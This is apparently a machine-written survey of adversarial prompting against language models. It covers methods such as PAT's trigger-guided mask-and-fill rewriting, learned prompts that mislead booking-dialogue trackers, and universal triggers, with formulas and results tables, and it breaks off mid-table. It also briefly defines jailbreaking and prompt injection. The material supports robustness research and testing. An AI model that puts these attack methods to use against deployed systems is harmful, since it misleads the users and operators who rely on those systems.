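# Adversarial prompting: prompts designed to make language models fail, and their use in attack and defence

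## What an adversarial prompt is and how a test is set up

An adversarial prompt is text built to make a language model fail at a task it usually performs correctly. Attackers can use such prompts to cause errors in a deployed system, and developers use them to find those errors first and to train better models. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a well-trained classifier mislabel a picture. Changes to text are harder to hide. *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that spelling and grammar correction catches crude alterations. Much of the research therefore concerns wording that still passes as ordinary language.

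### Prompts, blanks and templates

A language model assigns probabilities to text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models that learn by predicting the next word from masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by restoring blanked-out words. Almost all the large models behind chatbots are next-word models, but most early work on adversarial prompts used masked models because they are small, open to inspection and good at classifying text.

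If a tester blanks out "movie" in the film review "It is the best movie I have ever seen", a masked language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and "film" will probably rank high. The tester can use the same method to classify the review by adding "It was [blank]." and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" there. If "good" is more probable, the review counts as positive.

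The added sentence is a prompt: text that accompanies an input and turns the task into something the model already does. A prompt with a gap for the answer is also called a fill-in-the-blank template. The rule that translates "good" into "positive" and "bad" into "negative" is the verbalizer. One label may have several words, in which case Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PromptAttack*, add up their probabilities:

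$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} P(\text{blank} = w \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the review with its template, *y* is a label and *V<sub>y</sub>* is the set of words that stand for that label. These words need not be ones a person would choose. When Shi's group used an automatic procedure to pick three words per label for BERT, the negative set contained "coward", "Ordnance" and a fragment of a word.

In prompt-based fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on labelled reviews, each followed by the template, until the model reliably fills the blank with the right word. A few examples are enough. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) used 16 shots (labelled examples) for four of its six tasks and 64 for the other two. The specialised model keeps most of what the general model learned, including some of its weaknesses.

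A discrete prompt is made of words, such as "It was [blank]." A continuous prompt is made of trainable vectors, which are lists of numbers like those the model converts each word into before processing it. The vectors need not match any word, so a person cannot read them, but an optimisation procedure can adjust them in much finer steps than it can adjust words.

### Adversarial examples and the two uses of a prompt

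An adversarial example is an altered input that a person would still label as before but that the tested model, called the victim model, gets wrong. Suppose the victim *f* gives an original input *x* its correct label *y*, so that *f(x)* = *y*. The tester looks for an altered input *x′* for which *y* is still the correct label but *f(x′)* ≠ *y*. For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review positive. If the review is reworded as "It is the best film I have ever watched", which means much the same, and the classifier labels it negative, the reworded review is an adversarial example.

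An adversarial prompt can produce such an error in two ways. The first is to steer another model while that model rewrites the input. Yang and colleagues blank out some words of the review and put a misleading sentence, called the trigger, in front, which gives "It is a bad movie. It is the best [blank] I have ever [blank]." A masked language model fills the gaps, and the trigger influences its choice of words. The tester then deletes the trigger and passes only the rewritten review to the victim. Blanking and refilling words in this way is called mask-and-fill. *PromptAttack* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2023) applies it to requests that people make to booking systems.

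In the other use, the trigger stays in the input. Xu and Wang leave the review unchanged and insert a few words between it and the template: "It is the best movie I have ever seen. Loading Results View It was [blank]." The words "Loading Results View" are among the triggers their search produced. They don't read like part of a film review, but a reader would still see that the reviewer liked the film, so a wrong answer counts as the model's error.

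The difference matters for defending a model. A filter that looks for odd phrases may catch a trigger that remains in the text. A rewritten review contains no such trigger, and its wording may be clumsy or perfectly normal, so the filter may miss it.

Three unrelated methods are called PromptAttack, so a result credited to that name without authors could belong to any of them. Shi and colleagues' method searches for harmful words to add to the template, where they remain. Dong and colleagues' method uses a prompt to steer the rewriting of a text, but the prompt is not part of the rewritten text. In the method from *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023), the tester asks a chat model to rewrite a sentence so that the same model will misclassify it. The lead author of this paper is Xilie Xu, not the Yue Xu of *LinkPrompt*.

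### The tester's four choices

A tester has to decide which failure to look for. Misclassification means a model gives an input the wrong label, such as "negative" for the review above. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, such as a product page, so that, for instance, a shopping assistant recommends the seller's goods. Shayegani and colleagues treat all of these as adversarial attacks, whereas Xilie Xu and colleagues list adversarial attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate problems and use "adversarial attacks" only for altered inputs and task descriptions that cause wrong answers.

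Misclassification can be targeted, when the tester wants one particular wrong answer, or untargeted, when any wrong answer will do. With only two labels there is no difference, since a misclassified positive review can only be labelled negative. The distinction matters when there are more possible outputs. Dong and colleagues test dialogue state trackers, the components of booking systems that record what a user wants. From "I am looking for a cheap restaurant" the tracker should record the price range as "cheap". One version of their attack pushes the tracker away from the correct value, for example towards "expensive", and another is meant to make it record no value.

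The tester next decides how much access to assume. With full access, the tester knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the model's error and so help the tester choose words to try. With access to outputs only, the tester submits inputs and looks at the answers. With no access, the tester prepares the attack on another model and relies on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works against another. Xu and Wang assume a mixed case, with full access to a publicly available pre-trained model but none to the model fine-tuned from it or to the fine-tuning data. This is realistic because companies often build classifiers on open models and keep the results private.

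An attack can need more access to the victim model than its description suggests. Yang and colleagues do not consult the victim during the rewriting, but they prepare 50 differently masked versions of each input and need the victim's answers to find out which ones succeeded. Dong and colleagues state that their method needs only the tracker's output. That fits their discrete prompts, which they build from the tracker's predictions. However, they tune their continuous prompts by optimising the tracker's loss (a numerical measure of its error) while its parameters stay fixed, which usually requires gradients. Their output-only claim therefore does not cover the continuous version on the tracker used for tuning, although it is reasonable for the other trackers, which receive the finished examples.

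A tester must also choose between attacking each input separately and attacking all of them with one phrase. A separate attack can adapt to its input, but every new input needs a new attack. A universal trigger, one fixed phrase meant to cause errors on any input, has to be found only once and can then be reused, but it cannot fit the content of every text. Xu and Wang accept this and require only that the trigger's words fit together. The rewriting methods fall between the two approaches. Yang's group use the same trigger for every positive review, and Dong's group use one continuous prompt for all requests, but the rewritten text is different each time.

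Finally, the tester must decide what has to stay unchanged for an error to count. If the rewriting yields "It is the worst movie I have ever seen" and the classifier labels it negative, the classifier is right and the attack has failed. Yang and colleagues therefore require that a human judge would still find the meaning unchanged, and they use a dictionary of antonyms to block the most obvious reversals. The requirement is easier to define for a restaurant request. Dong and colleagues never blank out the requested values, so "cheap" remains in the sentence. Xilie Xu and colleagues set numerical limits on the share of words that may change and on the loss of similarity in meaning, and use the original sentence if a rewriting exceeds them. All of these checks approximate a person's judgement, some more loosely than others.

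### Three central studies compared

The journal version by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), *A prompt-based approach to adversarial example generation and robustness enhancement*, has a slightly different title from the preprint and covers more victim models. It went online in June 2023 and appeared in a 2024 issue. The table lists it with the other two studies. One of the victim models, BiLSTM, is an older kind of network that is not derived from a pre-trained language model, so success against it is evidence of transfer.

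| | Yang and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Xu and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *A prompt-based approach to adversarial example generation and robustness enhancement* | *PromptAttack: Probing Dialogue State Trackers with Adversarial Prompts* | *LinkPrompt: Natural and Universal Adversarial Attacks on Prompt-based Language Models* |
| Date | Preprint 2022; journal 2023 (online) and 2024 (issue) | June 2023 | 2024 |
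| Task | Sentiment of film reviews; whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Recording users' wishes in booking dialogues | Sentiment, news topic, hate speech, fake news and fake reviews |
| Models tested | BERT, RoBERTa, BART, BiLSTM | TripPy, CoCo, SimpleTOD, TRADE | RoBERTa-large; for transfer, BERT-large, Llama2 and GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Use of the prompt | Steers a rewriting, then removed | Steers a rewriting, then removed | Stays in the input |
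| Failure sought | Wrong label | Wrong or missing value | Wrong label |
| Access assumed | None during rewriting | Outputs for discrete prompts; the loss of TripPy for continuous ones | Full for the pre-trained model, none for the fine-tuned one |
| Scope | Each input rewritten separately | Each request rewritten separately | One phrase for all inputs |
| What must stay unchanged | The meaning, as a person would judge it | The requested values and words tied to them | The original text, to which the trigger is added |

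### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the model err. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs the model answers correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs it still answers correctly after the tester has tried the attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and lower perplexity roughly indicates more fluent text.

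Papers differ on which inputs they count for the success rate. Xu and Wang count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If *D′* is the set of those inputs, *t* the trigger and *p* the template, their definition is

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x \oplus t \oplus p) \neq y\right]$$

where ⊕ joins pieces of text and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under this definition the three measures are linked, as long as the tester leaves alone the inputs that were wrong to begin with: accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. In the preprint by Yang and colleagues, BERT had a clean accuracy of 89.60% on short film reviews and the rewriting attack succeeded on 43.02%. The product is about 51%, which matches the accuracy under attack that they report. Dong and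 colleagues instead define the rate as the proportion of generated adversarial examples that mislead the tracker, so their percentages do not compare directly with those of the other two studies.

Accuracy here means joint goal accuracy, a strict measure that counts a turn of the dialogue as correct only if the tracker gets every value right. A tracker that gets the area and the type of food right but misses the price range scores nothing for that turn. Even without an attack, the four trackers reached only 49.4% to 62.6%.

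No fixed perplexity score can serve as a pass mark, because perplexity depends on the kind of text and on the model that computes it. Yang's and Dong's groups both use GPT-2, an early next-word model. In the dialogue study, the unaltered requests averaged 173.7, and a baseline that swaps, inserts and deletes words raised the average to 773.8. A tester who reports the perplexity of the attacked texts should therefore also report that of the originals.

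## Rewriting one input at a time under a misleading prompt (Yang et al.)

Before researchers used prompts to rewrite texts, many attacks on text classifiers searched for synonyms by replacing a word, checking how the victim model's answer shifted, and keeping the replacements that pushed it towards an error. Yang and colleagues proposed their prompt-based attack, PAT, as an alternative without this search. They compared it mainly with TextFooler, a synonym attack that had misled BERT on most of the texts in its developers' tests.

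### Searching for synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, start TextFooler by finding out which words the victim relies on. They delete one word at a time, submit each shortened text and record the victim's confidence in the correct label. If *F<sub>Y</sub>(X)* is its confidence in the correct label *Y* for the full text *X*, the importance of the word *w<sub>i</sub>* is

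$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "It is the best movie I have ever seen" is positive, but only 60% confident after "best" is deleted. "Best" then scores 0.35. If a deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. TextFooler skips common function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

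For the highest-ranked word, the tester collects up to 50 close neighbours from a set of word vectors in which synonyms lie near one another. The tester discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that lower a sentence-similarity score too far, then submits a version of the input with each remaining candidate to the victim. If any versions change the label, the attack ends with whichever of them is closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, the tester keeps the replacement that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves to the next word.

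The ranking matters a great deal. On MR, a collection of film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The ranking and trial replacements also require many queries, an average of 166 per text on MR and 1,134 on IMDB, whose film reviews average 215 words. The attacked model must also return confidence scores, which a deployed service may not show.

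Synonym lists take no account of context. Jin and colleagues report an error in which a man who "shows the ransom money" to another becomes one who "testify the ransom money", because the two verbs are synonyms in a different sense. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, therefore took replacement candidates from a masked language model, which favours words that suit the surrounding text. They left the original word in the input so that the model would propose something close to it. They point out that if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the text intact also means that BERT has to run only once to propose candidates for every position. On IMDB, this attack reduced the victim model's accuracy to 11.4%, against 13.6% for TextFooler, and needed 454 queries per text.

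A masked language model cannot reliably tell synonyms from antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gaps. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks but concede that some candidates still reverse the meaning or are unrelated to the original word. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem; their attack, ProAttacker, also uses a prompt to guide a masked language model. PAT is more prone to this problem than BERT-Attack because PAT, unlike BERT-Attack, blanks the words out.

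### How PAT rewrites a text

The tester first blanks out a random 15% of the positions in the input, without checking which words matter to the victim model. This is about three words in a typical MR review and 32 in a typical IMDB review. The tester then adds a trigger that contradicts the correct label. For sentiment, the trigger is a short verdict on the film. For inference, where the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, the trigger is a phrase linking the two sentences, and only the hypothesis has blanks.

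| Correct label | Text that BERT receives |
|---|---|
| Positive | It is a bad movie, [review with blanks] |
| Negative | It is a good movie, [review with blanks] |
| Entailment | [premise] is contradictory with: [hypothesis with blanks] |
| Contradiction | [premise], implying that: [hypothesis with blanks] |
| Neutral | Either of the two inference templates |

The words around a blank steer the replacement towards words that fit the sentence, while the trigger steers it towards words that would suit a bad film or a contradictory hypothesis. Yang and colleagues expect the rewritten text to read naturally and keep its meaning for a person, while the model's internal representation of it shifts towards the wrong label.

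The method uses WordNet, a lexical database, to find antonyms and prevents BERT from using them. This can stop "good" from becoming "bad", but many words change a sentence's meaning without being antonyms of anything in it. The tester tries 50 random maskings of each input, deletes the trigger from each result and counts the attack as successful if the victim mislabels at least one of them.

One of the published examples starts from a positive review: "You watch for that sense of openness, the little surprises." It has ten words, so a 15% masking removes one or two. With "the" blanked out, BERT receives "It is a bad movie, You watch for that sense of openness, [blank] little surprises." It fills the gap with "of". Once the tester has removed the opening sentence, the victim reads "You watch for that sense of openness, of little surprises" and labels it negative. A person would still take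 it as praise, so the error is the victim's. (In the running text of the preprint, Yang and colleagues describe the replacement as "it", but the table of examples has "of" in both versions of the paper.)

TextFooler failed on this review. It could not have found PAT's change, because it skips "the" and considers only synonyms. PAT has an advantage here because it uses BERT, which can fill a gap with any word or even a punctuation mark.

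However, the example does not show that the trigger was responsible. "Of" has no negative tone, and BERT might have chosen it without any mention of a bad movie. A tester could check by filling the same 50 maskings with and without the trigger and comparing the success rates. The preprint does not make this comparison, so its figures combine the trigger's effect with that of many random rewordings.

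### Adding a sentence and training the filler

PAT can also lengthen a text. Yang and colleagues replace the final full stop with a comma, so that the sentence looks unfinished, and let GPT-2 continue it. They use GPT-2 because BERT would have too little context to fill a row of appended blanks with words that fit the rest of the text. They then apply the usual masking, trigger and filling to the longer text.

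In one case the original review likens a predictable film to a "beautifully sung holiday carol". GPT-2 adds that it is also one of the funniest movies the writer has ever seen. BERT then changes "holiday" to "Christmas" and "funniest" to "best", and the victim model's prediction switches from positive to negative even though the text has become more favourable. The original positive label is still correct, but the meaning has changed, since the reviewer never called the film funny or one of the best. The procedure doesn't require GPT-2's additions to match the review's sentiment, so other additions could weaken or contradict the original opinion.

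A further version, PAT*, trains BERT for its role as filler. The tester takes a known adversarial example, blanks out the words that differ from the original text and adds the trigger. BERT then learns to restore the words of the adversarial example. With *M* for the blanked positions, *a<sub>i</sub>* for the adversarial word at position *i*, *t* for the trigger and *x<sub>M</sub>* for the text with its blanks, the training minimises the cross-entropy

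$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log P(a_i \mid t \oplus x_M)$$

Training on fewer than 500 examples raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points. The examples came from TextFooler, so this version depends on the queries made in that earlier search, even if the rewriting itself requires none. The trained filler also picks up some of TextFooler's less natural word choices.

### Success against BERT and other models

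Yang and colleagues drew 200 random test items each from MR, IMDB and SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions, with hypotheses averaging eight words. Each table cell gives the attack success rate against BERT, followed by the perplexity of the adversarial examples. The success rates are the same in the preprint and the journal version, and the perplexities come from the preprint.

| | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
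|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, five candidates per word | 48.35% / 600.49 | 82.63% / 191.90 | 69.94% / 1,023.13 |
| PAT | 43.02% / 395.77 | 30.27% / 93.96 | 66.29% / 456.09 |
| PAT with trained filler (PAT*) | 55.31% / 590.32 | 53.51% / 148.49 | 84.00% / 602.43 |
| PAT with added sentence | 39.37% / 81.57 | 37.97% / 90.35 | 51.11% / 44.71 |
| PAT* with added sentence | 57.50% / 108.51 | 52.41% / 140.77 | 75.56% / 35.90 |

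Without training, PAT came close to TextFooler on the two short-text datasets but fell far behind on IMDB. With the trained filler, it overtook TextFooler on MR and SNLI, but its perplexity on MR rose almost to TextFooler's level.

The comparison understates what TextFooler can do. To reduce invalid substitutions, Yang and colleagues took its candidates from HowNet, another lexical database, and kept only the five most similar for each word. They acknowledge that its success rate exceeds 90% with the original 50 candidates. The accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for BERT imply success rates of about 87% on MR, 85% on IMDB and 96% on SNLI, so two of the three are slightly lower than that. The limit is reasonable because a longer synonym list admits more bad substitutes, but PAT had no such limit and could draw on BERT's whole vocabulary, apart from antonyms. The table therefore shows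 that PAT can approach a restricted synonym search on short texts, but not that it comes near the best a search can achieve.

In the journal version, Yang and colleagues add the stronger competitors BERT-Attack and SemPSO. SemPSO looks for combinations of substitutes with a particle swarm, in which many trial solutions move towards the better ones found so far. Against BERT, SemPSO succeeded on 73.63% of MR reviews and 92.51% of IMDB reviews, more than any version of PAT. On SNLI it reached 71.10%, above plain PAT but below PAT*. BERT-Attack beat plain PAT on both review collections but did worse on SNLI, where its success rate was 59.77%.

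The journal version adds two victim models, RoBERTa and BART, and PAT does better against them on short texts. On MR, it succeeded on 55.00% of reviews against RoBERTa and 58.75% against BART, compared with 41.99% and 44.21% for TextFooler. On IMDB, its success rate was below 30% against both. How PAT compares with search attacks therefore depends on the victim model as well as the text.

An attack with a lower success rate can still be useful. In the preprint, TextFooler had failed on 50.65% of the inputs where PAT succeeded against BERT on MR, 16.07% on IMDB and 27.19% on SNLI. A similar column in the journal version gives only 19.35% for MR, possibly because it counts only successes on inputs where all three search attacks failed. Either figure suggests that running both kinds of attack will find errors that one alone would miss.

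Yang and colleagues argue that PAT exposes weaknesses that fine-tuned classifiers inherit from the pre-trained model. However, PAT also worked against BiLSTM, the only victim model not built on a pre-trained one. It succeeded on 42.04% of MR reviews, 38.46% of IMDB reviews and 64.85% of SNLI pairs, roughly as often as against BERT and on IMDB more often. PAT therefore transfers well, but it does not need an inherited weakness to work. The inheritance claim still has some support, because TextFooler fooled BiLSTM far more often than BERT on MR (69.70% against 48.35%), whereas PAT did about equally well against both. BERT may therefore be relatively more exposed to PAT.

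### Long texts

According to Yang and colleagues, PAT does poorly on IMDB because the trigger comes at the start of a long text and has little influence further on. This is plausible, since when BERT fills a blank 150 words into a review, the words next to the blank are a much better guide to what belongs there than a remark at the start.

Random masking may also explain the result. Li and colleagues observe that classifiers tend to judge long reviews by only a few words, so an attack that finds those words can leave the rest alone. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changed just 4.4% of the words. PAT masks 15%, but at random. If the label depends on a single word, PAT has a 15% chance of masking it, but the chance of masking all the words that matter falls to about 1 in 2,000 if there are four. Long reviews are more likely to repeat their opinion in several places, so the unmasked passages may be enough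 for a correct label.

If the trigger is too far from the blanks, the tester should move it closer, which PAT allows because the trigger can go at the beginning, middle or end. If the problem is random masking, the tester should choose positions by their importance, which requires querying the victim model. Training the filler raised the success rate on IMDB from 30.27% to 53.51% while positions were still chosen at random, so the choice of replacement words clearly matters too.

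In an example from the journal version, very small changes to a long review of the film *Evil Ed* switch the predicted label from positive to negative. The rewrite changes a full stop to a comma and "however" to "yes", and adds "but" before "seriously". The reviewer still loves the film and recommends it.

### The wording of the trigger

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues tried four pairs of triggers against BERT on MR. The two triggers in a pair differ by one word. The approving trigger is used with negative reviews and the disapproving one with positive reviews. All four pairs are simply worded, but their success rates differ noticeably.

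| Pair of triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| It is a good/bad movie. | 43.02% |
| It is a funny/boring movie. | 37.43% |
| I like/hate the movie so much. | 35.71% |
| I think it is funny/boring. | 34.64% |

The best and worst pairs differ by about 15 reviews out of the roughly 179 that BERT classified correctly, and in a sample of that size part of the gap could be chance. If the difference is real, a trigger's strength depends on more than the opinion it expresses. "Bad" may work better than "boring" because it is more general, or "movie" may help by naming the subject. The preprint's data are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

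The 43.02% success rate in the main results comes from the best of the four pairs. Using "I think it is boring" instead would have given 34.64% and made the same victim seem more robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that trigger design needs further study. The journal version's table lists the same four pairs without success rates, so these figures come from the preprint alone.

### Fluency and meaning

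Yang and colleagues describe PAT's examples as more natural, fluent and diverse than those of search attacks, but several of the examples they print do not fit that description. In one negative review, BERT replaced "fleshed out" with "thinking going", so the film might have been better had it "been thinking going a little more". TextFooler's version of the same review, which includes the phrase "might experience been more satisfying", is no better. Another text ends with the puzzling remark that "it's hard to think of a better way to like it", where "like" replaced GPT-2's original "describe".

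A more serious problem is that PAT's rewrite may change the correct label, as in one inference example. The premise describes a guy riding a motorcycle near junk cars, and the hypothesis is "A man is riding a motorcycle", which follows from it. PAT turns the hypothesis into "A young, riding a motorcycle", and the victim model predicts "contradiction". That prediction is wrong, but "entailment" may no longer be right either, since the premise does not mention the rider's age. If a reader would now choose "neutral", the example fails the requirement that the original label still hold. TextFooler only changes "motorcycle" to "motorbike" in the same pair.

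Inference is especially prone to such shifts. Jin and colleagues give an example in which "kid" becomes "girl" in the hypothesis. The sentence still describes a running child, but it no longer follows from a premise that doesn't specify the child's sex. An antonym filter does not block this change, because "girl" is not the opposite of "kid".

Human ratings also suggest that alterations change the correct label more often for inference pairs than for reviews. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, the two labels matched for 92% of MR reviews but only 85% of SNLI pairs. In tests by Li and colleagues, alterations lowered human accuracy from 91% to 85% on IMDB reviews and from 90% to 70% on pairs from MNLI, another inference dataset. The PAT preprint contains no human ratings, so its success rates of 66.29% and 84.00% on SNLI may include many pairs whose correct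 label has changed.

Lower perplexity is the main numerical evidence for PAT's fluency. On MR and IMDB, PAT's examples have lower average perplexity than those of both TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The SNLI figures are less certain because the preprint and the journal version differ. PAT's perplexity against BERT is 456.09 in the preprint but 127.82 in the journal version, which lists 456.09 for SemPSO instead. Both PAT values are well below TextFooler's 1,023.13, but BERT-Attack's 317.36 lies between them, so the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether PAT or BERT-Attack is more fluent.

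The very low perplexities of the sentence-level attack may also be misleading. GPT-2 both generates the added sentence and computes the perplexity, and a model naturally assigns high probability to its own text. Much of the drop from 395.77 to 81.57 on MR may come from using the same model for both steps rather than from better rewriting.

The journal version also reports how similar the rewritten texts are to the originals. PAT averages about 97 to 98 against BERT, and TextFooler scores above 99 on all three collections. These scores are of little use for telling good rewritings from bad ones. Jin and colleagues, who measured similarity with a sentence encoder on a scale up to 1, reported only 0.65 on MR and 0.45 on SNLI for TextFooler, their own attack. They allowed more candidates, which explains part of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that the two papers measure similarity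 in quite different ways.

### What "no iterative queries" means

Yang and colleagues write that PAT does not need to query the victim iteratively, which is accurate if "iteratively" means that each attempt depends on the answer to the last. TextFooler needs the victim's response to its previous replacements before it can pick the next one, whereas PAT can prepare all 50 rewritings in advance. PAT also needs only the predicted labels, not the confidence scores. Hiding the scores or blocking users who keep submitting slight variations on the same text would therefore hinder PAT less than TextFooler, particularly if the tester spreads the submissions out.

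PAT can still use up to 50 queries per input. That is far fewer than the original TextFooler's average of 1,134 on IMDB, but on SNLI TextFooler needed only 60, and BERT-Attack needed 16 when it altered the hypothesis. Even on MR, PAT's advantage over the restricted TextFooler in the comparison may be small. For a 20-word review, the restricted TextFooler would need about 40 queries, about 20 to rank the words and another 20 to try five candidates for each of four words.

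An attacker with no access to the victim can still use PAT to produce 50 rewritings, but cannot tell which of them work and may get to submit only one. The relevant figure would then be the success rate of a single rewriting, which the preprint does not report. That rate cannot be higher than the rate for the best of 50 and is probably much lower. The reported success rates apply to a tester who can check every candidate, as developers usually can with their own models, and not to an outsider with a single attempt.

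## Testing dialogue systems with templated and learned prompts (Dong et al.)

Yang and colleagues could write their triggers by hand because a film review has only two labels, so one approving and one disapproving sentence were enough. A booking system has to pick out many kinds of information, each with many possible values, so two sentences are not enough. Dong and colleagues therefore produce their prompts automatically, either by filling in a template or by training vectors, and use them to steer the same kind of mask-and-fill rewriting.

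### What a tracker records

Suppose a user writes "I am looking for a cheap restaurant in the center of the city." The dialogue state tracker converts this into the slot-value pairs (restaurant-price range, cheap) and (restaurant-area, center). A slot is a detail the system may need for a booking, and its value is "none" until the user supplies one. The pairs form the belief state, which the system uses to search its database and choose a reply. If the tracker records "expensive" instead of "cheap", the system will suggest the wrong restaurants.

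The belief state accumulates over the conversation. If the user then asks for British food at 18:00, the tracker has to add the food and the time while keeping the area and the price range. The standard measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns with every pair right. With *B<sub>t</sub>* for the true state after turn *t*, *B̂<sub>t</sub>* for the tracker's version and *n* for the number of turns,

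$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{B}_t = B_t\right]$$

Dong et al. track 30 slots, so a tracker that got each slot right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole state right only about 55% of the time. An early mistake can also make the state wrong at every later turn, because the wrong value stays in it.

### Earlier tests of trackers

The usual test for trackers is MultiWOZ, which contains more than 10,000 booking dialogues. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) point out in *CoCo* that its test dialogues closely resemble its training dialogues. For slots such as hotel names and train destinations, at least 95% of the test values also appear in the training data. Some reasonable requests are very rare, such as those that give both the type of food and the number of people.

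Their method, CoCo, creates plausible variations of real conversations. It drops, changes or adds slots in the user's latest request, has a language model write a new request to match, and discards any that do not express the new goal. The accuracy of one tracker fell from 49.4% to 18.6%, whereas paraphrasing the original requests by translating them into German and back lowered accuracy by at most two points. CoCo tests whether a tracker can handle unfamiliar requests. Its conversations are not adversarial examples, because changing what the user wants also changes the correct answer.

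Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, imitate the noise of real conversations. Their toolkit changes individual words, paraphrases requests, simulates speech-recognition errors and adds the hesitations of spoken language, including self-corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge." It does not target the weaknesses of a particular tracker.

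Dong and colleagues consider this a limitation because adapting such rules to a new tracker could require more handwritten templates. They also think designing misleading prompts by hand, as Yang's group did, takes too long. They aim to learn the prompts from the tracker itself.

### Two ways to make the prompt

To build a discrete prompt, the tester first runs the tracker on the request. Given "I am looking for cheap food", the tracker returns (restaurant-price range, cheap). The tester then fills the template "belief states: [s] = [v];" with the slot's name and a random alternative value from a dictionary, producing "belief states: restaurant-price range = expensive;". This requires the tracker's prediction but not the annotated answer.

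For a continuous prompt, the tester puts a short sequence of vectors before the request. Dong and colleagues tune these vectors on TripPy, a tracker built on BERT that copies most values from the conversation. Each vector has 768 numbers, so with a prompt of five vectors, the tester adjusts 3,840 numbers and leaves TripPy's 110 million parameters unchanged.

There are two versions of the tuning. The first maximises the tracker's loss on the true state:

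$$p_{\text{max}} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,B)}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(B, f(p; e_u)\big)\right]$$

Here *u* is a request from the training set, *e<sub>u</sub>* is its representation as vectors, *B* is its true belief state, *f* is the tracker and *L* is the loss. The expectation averages over all training requests, so the tester looks for one prompt that raises the average loss as much as possible. For "I am looking for cheap food", any prompt that makes "cheap" less probable raises the loss, whether the tracker moves towards "expensive", "moderate" or no value.

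The second version gives the tracker a specific wrong answer. The tester replaces every value in the true state with "none", calls the emptied state *B*<sup>∅</sup>, and minimises the loss on it:

$$p_{\text{min}} = \arg\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(B^{\varnothing}, f(p; e_u)\big)\right]$$

If this succeeds, the tracker reads "cheap" and records nothing.

The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so an optimiser maximising it can raise the average by making the tracker extremely confident in a few wrong answers. Minimising avoids this problem because the loss cannot fall below zero. Dong and colleagues also reduce the risk by saving the prompt after each of ten passes through the training data and keeping the one that gives the lowest joint goal accuracy on separate validation dialogues.

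### From the prompt to a rewritten request

The tester next blanks out some of the words in the request, but never the requested values, words related to the slots, or common function words. This leaves at most four words to choose from in about 59% of requests. In "I am looking for a cheap restaurant", "looking" may be the only one. BERT then receives "belief states: restaurant-price range = expensive; I am [blank] for a cheap restaurant" and fills the gap. The tester deletes the prompt and gives the rewritten request to the tracker. A continuous prompt works the same way, except that its vectors go in front of the vectors for the request with blanks.

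The vectors are used differently in tuning and in the attack. During tuning, they are part of TripPy's input and can mislead it directly. In the attack, they only influence which words BERT produces, and TripPy never receives them. The method can still work because TripPy is built on the same version of BERT, so vectors that disturb one may well disturb the other. But the vectors are tuned without testing whether BERT's words mislead TripPy. Dong and colleagues also do not break down the errors by type, so it is unclear whether the prompt tuned towards "none" causes more missing values than the other one.

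### Results on four trackers

Dong and colleagues used MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the dataset. They built all their examples with TripPy and then tested them on three other trackers. SimpleTOD uses GPT-2 to write out the belief state as text, and TRADE also generates values word by word. The third tracker, CoCo, is TripPy trained with additional conversations generated by the method of the same name.

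Each cell gives joint goal accuracy under attack, followed by the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Attack | TripPy | CoCo | SimpleTOD | TRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| Word-level noise | 60.5 / 1.9 | 61.9 / 1.6 | 53.6 / 9.5 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Paraphrase | 60.3 / 5.6 | 61.5 / 4.7 | 52.6 / 19.3 | 48.8 / 14.1 |
| Speech disfluency | 56.5 / 9.3 | 56.1 / 11.4 | 38.8 / 36.6 | 31.7 / 39.9 |
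| BERT filling without a prompt | 58.9 / 5.0 | 60.1 / 4.8 | 49.6 / 16.4 | 45.9 / 11.5 |
| Discrete prompt | 53.6 / 16.0 | 53.7 / 16.9 | 38.9 / 37.9 | 35.8 / 34.0 |
| Continuous prompt, maximised loss | 53.3 / 16.3 | 54.1 / 16.3 | 25.0 / 60.0 | 35.7 / 34.1 |
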